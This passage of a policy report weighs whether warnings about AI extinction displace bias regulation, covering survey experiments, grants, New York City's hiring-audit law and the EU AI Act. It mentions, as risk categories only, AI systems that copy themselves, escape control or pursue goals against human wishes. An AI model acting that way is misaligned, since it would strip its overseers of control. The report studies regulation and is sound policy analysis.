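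| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | Study 1, 1–5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | Study 3, 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | Study 3, 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | Study 2, 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | Study 3, 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of immediate harm | Study 2, 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
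| Impact of immediate harm | Study 3, 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

P is the probability of a difference at least this large if the headlines had no effect. The two researchers registered 69 hypotheses. At the usual cut-off of 0.05, about three or four would pass by chance even if the headlines had no effect, so the adjusted figure accounts for the number of tests.

People who read about extinction came to see AI as more capable of causing it, but not as less capable of causing immediate harm. In Study 1, they saw AI as more capable of causing immediate harm as well.

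In Study 2, readers of the extinction headlines rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower, as the distraction claim predicts. The adjusted P of 0.051 narrowly misses the cut-off, but it is not meaningfully different from 0.049. The same readers also rated immediate harms as somewhat more likely, though the evidence for that is weaker. For someone who started at 7 on both scales, the two changes together would lower the product of impact and likelihood only from 49 to about 48.4.

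Study 3 did not replicate the fall. Its estimate of +0.11 (unadjusted P = 0.45) implies a 95% interval from about −0.18 to +0.40, which is compatible with a small distraction effect but not with the 0.42 found in Study 2. This doesn't quite rule out the earlier result, because the two estimates are 0.53 apart, more than chance would usually produce, and the experiments differed in ways that could matter. Participants in Study 2 each rated one randomly chosen immediate harm, whereas those in Study 3 rated the whole list. Half of the participants in Study 2 were British, and none in Study 3 were.

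Participants in Study 3 considered immediate harms more likely than existential ones, and AI more capable of causing them. But they rated the impact of the two as about equal, which is odd when one category includes the end of humanity. Perhaps they used the impact scale to express how much something worried them. Gruetzemacher, Pilditch and colleagues (2024), in *Implications for Governance in Public Perceptions of Societal-scale AI Risks*, got a more expected pattern when 400 registered US voters and 120 AI researchers rated 18 risks. Both groups considered existential risks much less likely than economic or ethical ones, and much more damaging. (The team had emailed 8,000 researchers, so the 120 may not be typical.)

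### What readers' ratings leave out

The distraction claim depends on attention being limited, as it is for a committee chair who cannot give every bill a hearing. Participants in these experiments did not face that limit, because they could rate every harm a 9. Hoes and Gilardi also asked some participants to rank harms or sign a petition, but their published test of distraction uses the ratings.

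The choice of control group also matters. The coefficients compare people who read extinction headlines with people who read no headlines. If an editor runs a story about extinction instead of one about biased hiring software, the better comparison is between the group that read about extinction and the group that read about immediate harms.

"Immediate harms" covers misinformation and lost jobs as well as bias, so concern about bias could fall while concern about jobs rose, and the average would barely change.

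By early 2024, participants, including those in the control group, had lived through a year of warnings about extinction, so five more headlines may have added little. The experiments also measured opinion in a single sitting and can't show how years of such coverage affect it.

The main limitation is that the participants were members of the public, not legislators, funders, editors or the people who draft laws. A senator's aide might cut the bias audit from a bill to make room for rules on dangerous models, yet care about discrimination as much as ever and give it the same rating in a survey. The experiments are good evidence that extinction stories do not make readers stop worrying about present harms, but they provide hardly any evidence about whether policymakers drop protections against those harms to make room for other rules.

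### Policies, searches and money after the 2023 warnings

The December 2023 blog analysis that Swoboda and colleagues cited looked for displacement closer to institutions, using policies, internet searches, social media followers, grants and a parallel with environmentalism. Its author works in AI governance, leans towards the side that worries about extinction, and complained that people on both sides had asserted their view without checking whether it was true.

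As evidence against crowding out in policy, the author cited President Biden's 2023 order on AI, as Swoboda's team later did, and bills on workers' rights, privacy, deepfakes and transparency that members of Congress had introduced that year. The author counted Britain's AI Safety Summit that November as some evidence of crowding out, because three of its four round tables on risk concerned subjects related to extinction and one concerned democracy, rights and fairness. But the author thought it natural for an international summit to discuss dangers that no country can handle alone, and the organisers had said that existing bodies were better placed to deal with bias.

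The author fitted a simple causal model to Google search data from January 2022 onwards to estimate how interest in extinction risk affected interest in other topics. The estimates are in standard deviations, a measure of how much searches for a topic normally vary.

| Search topic | Estimated effect of interest in extinction risk | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithmic Justice League (campaigns against biased AI) | +0.3 | 0.06 to 0.49 |
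| Algorithmic bias | +0.2 | −0.03 to 0.39 |
| AI ethics | −0.1 | −0.24 to −0.02 |
| Copyright | −0.3 | −0.44 to −0.10 |

The author named copyright as the only topic that may have suffered, but the interval for "AI ethics" also excludes zero, so interest in that topic may have dropped slightly too. Both figures are weak evidence because the model assumes that the hidden causes of interest in each topic are unrelated to one another, which the author admitted is false.

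Well-known critics of the extinction warnings gained Twitter followers faster during the quarrel than before it, so they were not ignored. But people may have followed them for the quarrel itself, and more followers for these critics does not necessarily mean more attention to problems such as biased hiring software.

The grants are more convincing. In 2021 the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League $570,000 over five years. In August 2023, after the extinction statement, it gave the league $1.33 million over three years, nearly four times as much per year. The foundation's support for the Distributed AI Research Institute, which also works on present harms, rose from about $330,000 to $550,000 a year. In November ten American philanthropies promised more than $200 million for work on such harms, without setting a timetable. But foundations can take months to decide on a grant,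 so some of these decisions may predate the warnings. A foundation that already funds AI ethics is also one of the least likely places for displacement to appear first.

One argument draws a parallel with environmentalism, where few people accuse climate campaigners of distracting from habitat loss or dirty air. The author was not persuaded by it. Most environmentalists agree that climate change is a grave threat, so they have little reason to quarrel over it, whereas people disagree deeply about extinction from AI. Climate change may also have drawn attention away from air pollution, which contributes to about a tenth of deaths worldwide, without much complaint. The share of deaths from air pollution has fallen, but perhaps it would have fallen faster with more attention.

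The author considered each strand of evidence weak and thought that together they gave only "some reason" to doubt the distraction claim. The author also argued that people should discuss how large the risks are instead of debating distraction, because agreement on the risks would end that debate.

Disagreement about the distraction claim is partly disagreement about the risks themselves. Someone who thinks extinction from AI is impossible will regard any attention to it as wasted, and no data on grants will change that. But two people who agree on every risk can still disagree about whether passing one bill makes another less likely to pass. A legislature weighing expected losses therefore needs a separate estimate of the chance that one rule blocks another.

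### Making people choose between harms

In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) made respondents choose between concerns about AI, so nobody could rate them all as important. On 20 and 21 October 2025, they asked 1,063 Americans which messages about AI would make them most likely to act, for example by signing a petition or contacting a representative. The researchers had written 18 messages, three on each of six themes: jobs, children, weapons of mass destruction, mental health, inequality and existential risk. Each respondent answered 15 questions, picking the strongest and the weakest of four randomly selected messages each time.

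Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children. Messages about existential risk came last overall, and last or second to last in most demographic groups, though 18- to 24-year-olds placed them fourth of six. If extinction moves the public least of these subjects, it is unlikely to have pushed the others out of people's minds. The team also found that Google searches for "AI extinction" peaked in late May 2023, when the Center for AI Safety published its statement, but were very low even then. Searches for "AI regulation" stayed near zero until August 2025, when news coverage of suicides linked to chatbots drove them up.

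The test is less useful to people who want bias rules. None of its six themes was discrimination, so it doesn't show how well a message about biased hiring or lending would do. The closest theme was inequality, which also did poorly, except among people aged 25 to 34. Weapons of mass destruction did better than inequality, and laws such as California's SB 53 cover AI's help with such weapons. People who want rules against catastrophic risks therefore have a message that moves the public more than extinction does.

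Trippenbach and colleagues want stronger rules against catastrophe, and they recommend pursuing them through public concern about jobs and children. Anger about chatbots and suicide, for instance, could lead to safety testing before release, independent audits and liability, which would also help against larger dangers. This reverses the distraction claim, since attention to a present harm would help pass rules on catastrophic risk. They concede that the strategy may not work and that legislators might stop at age limits for chatbots. They tested messages rather than laws, so their results don't show whether the strategy would lead to such rules.

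Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, ran a three-round Delphi study from September to November 2025. Experts answered the same questions in each round and saw one another's anonymous ratings and reasons between rounds. The study included 272 experts from 37 countries, of whom 214 completed all three rounds. For each of 24 risks, experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm by 2030, from negligible to catastrophic. Catastrophic harm meant, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. The experts did this once assuming that governments and companies carry on as now, and once assuming that governments and companies make cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks.

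The five risks with the highest average severity were:

| Risk | Severity (1–5) | Chance of catastrophe as things stand | Chance with cost-effective efforts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities in AI systems | 3.49 | 21.5% | 12% |
| Competitive races between developers or states | 3.49 | 16.6% | 7% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% | 12% |
| Concentration of power | 3.47 | 18.0% | 11% |
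| False or misleading information | 3.44 | 12.8% | between 5% and 10% |

The table includes neither discrimination nor AI that pursues its own goals against human wishes, the danger closest to the extinction warnings of 2023. Saeri and colleagues also asked every expert to pick up to three of the 24 risks as top concerns, and neither of these two was among the five picked most often. Weapons and cyberattacks came first with 26.8%, followed by concentration of power with 23.5%. Large-scale disinformation and influence, the loss of a shared reality, and dangerous capabilities each had about 22%.

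The experts still put the chance of catastrophe from discrimination above 5%, even with efforts to reduce it. For unequal treatment, catastrophe meant "systemic oppression at global scale" rather than a million deaths, and the team admits that its levels may not match across kinds of harm. One expert expected mostly "substantial" harm from discrimination, with a 30% chance of "severe" harm, because companies were spreading biased systems through hiring, credit, insurance and health care without adequate safeguards.

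The percentages are probably too high overall, because experts rated severity only in fields they claimed to know, and people tend to study the risks that worry them. The Commonwealth Bank of Australia paid for the work and reviewed its design, though the team states that the bank did not influence the results. As a lender, the bank has an interest in how people rate discrimination by AI, but nothing in the figures suggests that they were skewed in its favour. The larger problem for testing the distraction claim is that nobody put the same questions to the same panel before 2023, so the ratings show experts' views in late 2025 but not whether the extinction warnings had changed their priorities.

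### Polls since September 2026

Both of those studies predate the surge of public concern in the autumn of 2026. On 8 September Jacob Coxon, who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned and wrote that neither company was acting responsibly. Days later, according to SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026), a senior safety researcher put the chance of AI killing everyone within ten years above one in ten. The blog also cites an earlier YouGov poll, from October 2025, in which 53% of 1,770 American adults said AI was somewhat or very likely to destroy humanity.

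A week after Coxon's resignation, 63% of Americans feared that AI could end humanity, according to Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* (2026). The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026), apparently about the same poll, gave a much milder description, saying that about two-thirds of respondents saw a "moderate risk". At the end of the month, Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 73% were concerned about a threat to human survival.

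The figures 53, 63 and 73 are not directly comparable, because the pollsters asked different questions and a person can be concerned about a danger while thinking it unlikely. YouGov has asked about the end of humanity since 2023. Its *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that concern rose from 42% to 61% among liberals but barely changed among conservatives, from 45% to 44%. Some of the rise among liberals may have come before September. American liberals are usually more likely to support laws against discrimination, so any loss of interest in bias rules should be looked for among them.

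The headline results of these polls don't include discrimination, so they would not show a fall in concern about it. They do show that Americans also worry about AI risks other than extinction. Brian O'Neill, a computer scientist at Quinnipiac, commented that Americans were "much more worried" about people using AI to harm others than about AI itself threatening humans. An Associated Press poll in October, reported in Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026), found concern about jobs in both parties. Later that month, Marketplace's *AI is high on the list of what Americans fear most* (2026) covered a Chapman University survey in which Americans feared AI's effects on politics and the economy more than climate change. If the public has become less concerned about bias because of other AI risks, worry about jobs is at least as likely a cause as worry about extinction.

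### How to test the claim on legislatures

The surge of warnings in September 2026 allows a better test of the distraction claim. ChatGPT's recent release confounded any comparison in 2023, but AI was already in wide use when the 2026 warnings came. Most state legislatures begin their sessions in January, so researchers could still register a method before lawmakers vote on the next round of bills.

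They would first measure how much attention to extinction rose in each state, from local news and searches. Then they would count what legislatures did about bias before and after September: bills, hours of hearings, staff assigned, and money for the agencies that enforce discrimination law. The quantity of interest is a difference between two changes:

displacement = (change in work on bias where attention to extinction rose most) − (change where it rose least)

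Suppose that each state in both groups used to introduce ten bias bills a session. In the next session, the high-attention states introduce 12 each and the low-attention states 15, so the difference between their increases is 2 − 5 = −3. Each high-attention state has three fewer bias bills than it would otherwise have had, even though bias bills became more common everywhere, an increase that someone in 2023 would have cited as proof that nothing was displaced.

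That conclusion holds only if the two groups of states would have changed alike without the surge. They might not have, because high-attention states may have more liberal voters or more AI companies with lobbyists. Researchers could check whether the groups changed alike in earlier sessions, and whether discrimination bills unrelated to AI changed in the same way. They should also count catastrophic-risk bills. If those multiplied while bias bills held steady, legislators took the time from some other subject. Researchers could test the reverse claim, that bias rules crowd out rules against catastrophe, by making a similar comparison after a large scandal over biased software, with the roles of the two kinds of bill swapped.

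Counting bills would not show when an aide cuts an audit requirement from a draft. To find such cuts, researchers would have to compare successive versions of each bill, ideally using readers who don't know which group the state is in, and ask committee staff what they dropped and why. With just fifty states, researchers could detect only a large effect. They would also need to follow several sessions, because a bill that a committee shelves in 2027 may come back in 2029.

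## New York City's audit law for hiring software

Local Law 144 bars employers in New York City from using certain hiring software unless an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. The City Council passed the law in November 2021, and the city began enforcing it in July 2023. *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024) calls it the first law in the world to require published bias audits of commercial algorithms. The law's scope had already shrunk by the end of 2022, before the open letter on pausing AI, so the extinction warnings of 2023 can't have caused this.

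### What an employer has to do

The City of New York's *Local Law 144 of 2021, Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2021), which also contains the later rules and official guidance, puts duties on employers and employment agencies but none on the vendors that build the software. A wider Colorado law later put duties on developers too. The New York law applies to jobs based at a city office, even part of the time, and to remote jobs attached to one. It covers software that screens applicants at any stage, even if a person makes the final choice. It doesn't cover software that searches a bank of résumés for people to invite, because those people have not applied.

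An employer with a covered tool goes through four steps:

1. It finds an auditor who did not help to build, sell or use the tool and has no job with, or financial interest in, the employer or the vendor. The city neither licenses auditors nor keeps a list of them.
2. The auditor compares how the tool has treated applicants of different sexes and races, using records of its past decisions. If there are too few records, the auditor can use test data and must explain where the data came from.
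3. The employer posts a summary on its website, with the date of the audit, the source of the data, the number of applicants in each group and the results.
4. At least ten business days before using the tool, the employer tells applicants who live in the city that it will do so, and which qualifications or characteristics the tool assesses.

An employer can complete the last step by posting one standing notice on its website. The notice must explain how to request another selection process or an accommodation, for example for a disability, but Local Law 144 does not require the employer to offer another process. The penalty is up to $500 for a first violation and $500 to $1,500 for later ones, and each day of unlawful use is a separate violation.

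### The impact ratio

The auditor first works out each group's selection rate, the share of its applicants whom the tool moves forward, and then compares it with the rate of the most successful group:

impact ratio = selection rate of the group ÷ selection rate of the most selected group

Suppose a tool selects 100 of 200 men and 45 of 150 women. The selection rates are 50% and 30%, so the women's impact ratio is 30 ÷ 50 = 0.60. US employment regulators have long used a four-fifths guideline, under which a ratio below 0.80 suggests disparate impact and warrants review. The tool would have had to select 60 women to reach 0.80. The guideline is only a rule of thumb, since an employer can sometimes justify a lower ratio and a higher one does not rule out discrimination.

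Local Law 144 does not mention the guideline and sets no minimum. An employer whose audit shows 0.60 must publish that figure but may then keep using the tool under this law. Other laws still forbid discrimination, and the city refers complaints about it to its Commission on Human Rights. The drafters seem to have hoped that publicity and applicants' choices about where to apply would push employers towards fairer tools.

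The auditor repeats the calculation for sex, for race and ethnicity, and for combinations of them. In the City of New York's own example, women as a whole have a ratio of 0.98, but Native American women have a ratio of 0.79 because the tool selected 7 of the 17 in the data. Selecting one more would have raised their ratio to 0.90. Because small groups produce unstable ratios, auditors may leave out any group that makes up less than 2% of the data. Wright and colleagues found that published audits omitted a fifth of the ratios for this reason, most of them for indigenous groups.

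An employer can also rely on an audit of several employers' pooled records if it has contributed its own. Suppose the employer with the ratio of 0.60 pools its records with a larger one that selected 1,000 of 2,000 men and 750 of 1,500 women. Together they selected 1,100 of 2,200 men and 795 of 1,650 women, a ratio of 0.96. The smaller employer can publish that figure, which hides its own ratio of 0.60.

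Some tools give scores instead of selecting people. For these, the city first proposed comparing the groups' average scores, then switched to comparing the share of each group that scores above the median. *Local Law 144* (Filippi, Zannone and colleagues, 2023) argues that neither measure reliably detects bias, because both ignore much of the distribution. If 50 of 100 men and 50 of 100 women score above the median, the ratio of those shares is a perfect 1.00. But the top 20 scorers could all be men, in which case an employer that interviews only those 20 would meet no women.

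The required calculations also leave out age and disability. In the first US settlement over biased hiring software, in 2023, iTutorGroup paid $365,000 over a system that automatically rejected older applicants. An audit under the New York law would not have tested that system for age bias.

### How the definition narrowed

The law covers only software that employers use "to substantially assist or replace" human judgment. That phrase was added late, and SHRM, an association of human resources professionals, reports that earlier drafts covered most automated hiring tools. For *Auditing Work*, Groves, Metcalf and colleagues (2024) interviewed 17 auditors and other experts. Those who knew how the law was drafted said AI vendors and large employers had lobbied to weaken the definition.

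The Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which enforces the law, then had to define "substantially assist". Under its rules, a tool is covered only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including a person's. An employer that gives a score 40% of the weight and three other factors 20% each needs an audit. An employer that gives the same score and an interview 50% each does not, even though the score has more weight than in the first case.

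The department's first proposal, in September 2022, also covered output that employers use to "overrule or modify" a conclusion. In December the department deleted "or modify". The first version would probably have covered a score that moves a recruiter's favourite from first place to fourth, but the second may not. The final rule, in April 2023, then slightly broadened what counts as AI by dropping a condition that developers must have refined the software with particular statistical methods. It still excludes formulas whose weights a person sets by hand, even if the aim is to discriminate.

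Groves and colleagues sorted by source the 46 comments the department received in January 2023, between its second proposal and the final rule. Thirteen came from civil society groups, seven from developers, six from employment law firms, four from audit firms and three from hiring platforms. Labour unions were poorly represented, and few comments described what the details would mean for applicants.

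| Issue | What commenters wanted | Final rule |
|---|---|---|
| "Substantially assist" | Industry wanted to keep the test; civil society groups wanted it removed | The test stayed |
| Independent auditors | One platform preferred an internal team; audit firms supported independence | Auditors must be independent |
| Ten days' notice | One vendor called it a burden | The ten days stayed |

The department could not grant what the civil society groups asked for, because the Council had written "substantially assist" into the law and the most the department could do was interpret the phrase more broadly. The groups also disagreed about whether to revise the law or scrap it, and one coalition opposed it because it did not cover software that assigns work or disciplines staff. On the employers' side, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2023) told the department that AI had become essential for helping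 employers avoid their own unconscious bias. An audit is a good way to check whether a given tool does this.

### Missing audits

In October and November 2023, 155 students at Cornell University searched the websites of 391 employers for audits and notices, spending up to half an hour on each employer. Wright and colleagues checked the students' findings and wrote to the employers to ask what the search had missed.

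| Employers | Number | Posted an audit | Posted a notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| With job openings in the city | 267 | 14 | 12 |
| Without job openings in the city | 124 | 4 | 1 |
| All | 391 | 18 | 13 |

Only 11 employers had posted both. Press reports usually quote 18 out of 391, but nearly a third of the 391 employers had no opening in the city at the time, so 14 out of 267, or about 5%, is the fairer figure.

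Even that figure is not a compliance rate, because an employer without an audit may use no such software, may have decided that its software falls outside the definition, or may be breaking the law, and an outsider can't tell which. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance". Of the 26 employers that answered their letters, 23 said that the law did not apply to them. The students did not apply for any jobs, so they could not see notices that employers send only to applicants. The sample also over-represented firms that hire Cornell graduates.

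The published results look suspiciously good. Only 9 of 386 impact ratios were below 0.80, whereas auditors told Groves and colleagues that many of the tools on the market, perhaps most, fall short of that guideline. Several auditors had clients who paid for an audit of a covered tool and then declined to post it. (The two studies share two authors and draw on some of the same evidence, so they are not fully independent of each other.)

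Withholding a bad result can make financial sense. The fine for a full year is at most $1,500 × 365 = $547,500, so if the chance of paying it is 1%, the expected cost is $5,475. Posting a ratio of 0.60 gives evidence to anyone who wants to sue for discrimination. If a lawsuit would cost as much as iTutorGroup's settlement, posting is cheaper only if it raises the chance of that lawsuit by less than 1.5 percentage points. The law therefore puts employers who post bad results at a disadvantage unless the city is fairly likely to catch those who don't.

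The New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, examined the work of the city department that enforces the law from July 2023 to June 2025 and called its enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The department relied on complaints, but when the Comptroller's staff made test calls to the city's 311 hotline, operators sent 75% of them to the wrong place. The department had reviewed the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff reviewed the same 32 companies and found at least 17 possible problems. The department had not used its own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office. It accepted most of the Comptroller's recommendations, including better handling of complaints and, where appropriate, demonstrations of the tools.

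### New enforcers in 2026

Sam Levine, who ran consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission under President Biden, became the department's commissioner early in 2026. Mayor Zohran Mamdani has since given the department more money and staff, and it has a new research and analytics division, according to WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026). The law firm names algorithmic decision-making as one of Levine's early priorities and advises companies to list the hiring tools they use. But his better-known initiatives concern prices and subscriptions, and even with more staff, the department cannot apply the law to a tool if the definition excludes it.

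In October the City Council held a hearing on a new package of AI bills. In *Committee of the Whole Hearing on Artificial Intelligence Legislative Proposals*, Tomkowitz (2026) objected on behalf of the U.S. Chamber of Commerce to broad definitions and overlapping penalties. He added that because the state had recently enacted the RAISE Act, its law on catastrophic risk, the Council should ask whether it needed these bills at all. This is close to what the distraction claim predicts, since a business group is using a catastrophic-risk rule to argue against other AI rules. But the terms the Chamber objected to, such as "chatbot" and "AI advertisement", suggest that much of the package is not about bias.

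### Capture, drafting and enforcement

The narrow definition is the part of Local Law 144 that looks most like capture by weakening. Vendors and large employers pressed for it through lobbying and public comments. If we take the long-standing ban on discrimination in hiring as the public interest, the narrow definition works against it, because biased tools escape audits when employers give them slightly less weight. The broader early drafts suggest what the Council might have passed without that pressure.

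Capture is the more likely explanation for the narrower law, but dated drafts could change that. The account of the lobbying comes from unnamed interviewees, some of whom earn their living from audits, and some of the researchers had submitted comments on the civil society side. No lobbying record or marked-up draft shows who proposed "substantially assist". The Council may also have narrowed the law for a decent reason, such as sparing employers an annual audit of software that hardly affects their decisions.

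The law's other weaknesses probably have other causes. Groves and colleagues attribute the exemption for vendors mainly to the limits of the city's jurisdiction, since most vendors are based elsewhere. The lack of a minimum ratio is consistent with the drafters' faith in transparency, and neither study reports that companies lobbied against one. The department chose not to create a public register of audits, so researchers and applicants had to search websites for them. The misrouted calls and unused workbook seem to reflect a lack of capacity. Employers benefited from all of these weaknesses, but nothing suggests that they caused them.

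Industry also lost on two of the three issues in the comments. The department insisted on independent auditors after a hiring platform asked to use its own staff, which a captured department would hardly have done.

### What the audit firms gain

Audit firms also have a financial interest in the law, because it forces employers to buy audits. They earn more if the law covers more tools and requires more tests, and several have argued for better or wider testing. Filippi and colleagues, who criticised the city's measures, worked for the audit firm Holistic AI. In *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems* (2025), Galdon Clavell and González Sendino describe software that their firm, Eticas, built to help employers comply, and offer lessons to other cities and states that want similar laws. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (2024), by people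 who also publish audits under the New York law, adds checks on governance and risk to the ratios the law requires.

The audit firms' criticisms can be right even if the firms profit from them, and the median measure is flawed. The firms also didn't get the most profitable law for them, since its narrow definition excluded most of their potential customers. Anyone who is independent can do the audits, so the charge of capture by exclusion fits less well than it would if the city licensed auditors on terms that only established firms could meet.

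The more serious problem is that auditors depend on the companies they audit. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) says the rules let auditors decide how to get access to the system, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. One auditor told Groves and colleagues that a bad-faith auditor could easily pick data that "would give stellar results", but denied ever doing so. Two others said that advising companies on responsible AI paid better than audits, and some firms sell both services to the same client. American law restricts this in financial auditing because an accountant who hopes to sell advice has a reason to be lenient in the audit. New York could weaken that incentive by assigning auditors itself and paying them from a fee on employers.

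## The EU AI Act, which regulates both

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 contains both bias rules and catastrophic-risk rules. Two years later, lawmakers postponed most of the bias rules. As of December 2026, the duties on developers of the most capable models are in force, but the duty to check hiring, lending and similar software for bias will not apply until December 2027.

### Bias rules for high-risk uses

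The Act regulates AI systems mainly by what people use them for. National Law Review lists employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure among the high-risk uses. The company that develops a system for one of these uses, called the provider, must examine its training and test data for bias. The current text of this duty, the European Commission's *Article 10*, covers biases likely to harm health or safety, damage fundamental rights or lead to discrimination that EU law forbids. The provider must take "appropriate measures" to detect, prevent and mitigate them.

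The data must also be "sufficiently representative" of the people on whom the system will be used. This is a separate requirement because representative data can still be biased. For example, if half of a hiring tool's training records belong to women, but past managers rated women lower than equally good men, the tool will still learn to rate men higher.

New York City's audit law requires employers to publish a comparison of outcomes by group for a tool already in use. Article 10 applies earlier, to the developer's data. It sets no minimum ratio and doesn't require the provider to publish results by group.

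Testing whether a tool treats ethnic groups differently requires knowing the applicants' ethnicity. EU data protection law generally forbids companies to process such data, along with data on religion, health and sexual orientation, though not on sex or age. The Act makes an exception for correcting bias, which used to cover only providers of high-risk systems. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) extended it to deployers and to other systems, such as software that scores applications for public permits, but the new paragraph "does not create any obligation" to look for bias. A company may use the sensitive data only if other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be enough. It must restrict access to the data, not share them, and delete them once it has corrected the bias or the retention period has ended.

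Some deployers also have to assess a system's effect on people's rights before they first use it. The European Commission's *Article 27* sets out what this fundamental rights impact assessment contains:

- how, for how long and how often the deployer will use the system
- which groups of people it is likely to affect, and the specific harms they risk
- how humans will oversee it
- what the deployer will do if the harm occurs, including how people can complain

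The deployer sends the results to a national authority. The duty covers public bodies, private companies that provide public services, lenders that score borrowers, and insurers that price life or health cover. An ordinary private employer that buys hiring software does not have to do an assessment.

### Catastrophic-risk rules for models

A separate chapter of the Act regulates general-purpose AI models, whatever people use them for. Its heaviest duties apply to models "with systemic risk". *Article 51* presumes that a model belongs in this class if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold. The European Commission, the EU's executive, can also designate a model trained with fewer operations if its capabilities or impact are equivalent.

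A common approximation shows how large such a model is. Let N be the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers in the model) and D the number of tokens (words or fragments of words) that it processes in training:

training operations ≈ 6 × N × D

Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes about 6 × 10^11 × 1.5 × 10^13 = 9 × 10^24 operations, just under the threshold. With 20 trillion tokens, it takes 1.2 × 10^25, and the model is subject to the heavier duties. The count is cumulative, so further training can also push a model over the threshold.

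artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55* gives the duties that follow. The developer must evaluate the model, including by adversarial testing, in which testers try to make it misbehave. It must assess and mitigate systemic risks, report serious incidents to the AI Office (the Commission's enforcement body) without undue delay, and protect the model against theft and attack.

The Act defines systemic risk much more broadly than California defines catastrophic risk, and it sets no minimum number of deaths or dollars in damage. The risk must be specific to the "high-impact capabilities" of these models, have a significant impact on the EU market, and be able to spread at scale. That impact can come from the models' reach or from harm to health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole.

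In the Act's preamble, the European Commission's *Recital 110* gives examples of systemic risk: weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control and models that copy themselves, but also "harmful bias and discrimination". The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024), a set of questions and answers, also gave discrimination at scale as an example. The rules on systemic risk could therefore have become bias rules too, depending on how the details were filled in.

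### The bargaining of 2023

The Commission's 2021 proposal had no chapter on general-purpose models. The Council, which represents the member states' governments, and the European Parliament added one later, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025). ChatGPT's release in November 2022 had made the gap obvious, because the proposal regulated uses of AI and hardly touched the developer of a model with thousands of possible uses. In June 2023 the Parliament voted for duties on all developers of "foundation models", which are roughly the same as general-purpose models. Developers would have had to reduce foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, and examine their training data for bias.

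OpenAI began lobbying before ChatGPT came out. In September 2022 it sent EU officials a white paper, which *Time* magazine published the following June. In it, OpenAI argued that GPT-3, its main language model at the time, was not a high-risk system in itself, though customers might put it to high-risk uses. A European think tank executive described to Wei and colleagues the same aim of exempting developers of general-purpose models from requirements and leaving those requirements to deployers.

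The white paper is compatible with Sam Altman's request to US senators eight months later, because he wanted licences only for systems far beyond GPT-3. But a company would also take both positions if it preferred strict rules for hypothetical products to moderate rules for the one it sells.

In November 2023 France, Germany and Italy almost removed the binding duties on models by proposing that developers regulate themselves through codes of conduct, at first without penalties. France had Mistral and Germany had Aleph Alpha, start-ups that their governments hoped would compete with American companies, and Mistral's chief executive argued publicly for regulating products instead of models. Cédric O, the French minister for digital affairs until 2022, was one of Mistral's advisers and shareholders. *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, by Birhane, Angius and colleagues, cites his move from government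 to Mistral as an example of the revolving door. His move gave Mistral access to people in government, but France had its own reasons to protect a national champion, and his role doesn't show who persuaded whom.

*Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. & Council of June 13, 2024* (Smuha, 2025) describes the compromise that the negotiators reached that December. All developers of general-purpose models have to document them and respect copyright, with some relief for open-source models. Only developers of models above the threshold have to deal with systemic risk. A European researcher told Wei and colleagues that companies had tried to raise the threshold and widen the open-source exemption.

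The companies did worse under the final Act than they would have under the 2021 proposal, which didn't regulate models, or the November plan, but better than under the Parliament's text, because duties to reduce risks now covered only the largest models. The Act also weakened the duty to examine training data for bias. Developers must document any methods they use to detect bias, but they don't have to use any.

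The computing-power threshold is easier to defend for catastrophic risks than for bias. A model's ability to help build a weapon or escape control grows with its capabilities, which computing power roughly measures, but a small model can be just as prejudiced as a large one. If the Parliament's version represents the public interest, the removal of the bias check is a plausible case of regulatory capture by weakening a rule, though no public record shows which company, if any, asked for the cut.

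Little in the negotiations supports Joanna Bryson's charge that the extinction statement was meant to slow or misdirect the AI Act. OpenAI lobbied against duties on models, and warnings of extinction, if they had any effect in Brussels, made such duties more likely. France, Germany and Italy wanted the law to concentrate on uses of AI, which is where its bias rules apply. The law the companies preferred in 2023 would have kept the bias rules and dropped the catastrophic-risk rules.

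### The Code of Practice

The instructions for assessing a systemic risk are in a Code of Practice, not in the Act itself. Independent experts wrote the Code for the Commission between late 2024 and July 2025, and companies, academics and civil society groups commented on each draft. Signing is voluntary, and Meta refused, but a developer that doesn't sign has to show the Commission that it complies with the Act in some other adequate way.

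The drafts of the EU's general-purpose AI code of practice differed on which risks every signatory has to assess. A&O Shearman's *European Commission publishes first draft of GPAI Code of Practice* and Mondaq's *EU unveils first draft of general-purpose AI code of practice* describe the first draft's list, and Tech Policy Press' *Human Rights Are Universal, Not Optional* describes the third draft's list.

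| Risk | First draft, November 2024 | Third draft, March 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | Compulsory | Compulsory |
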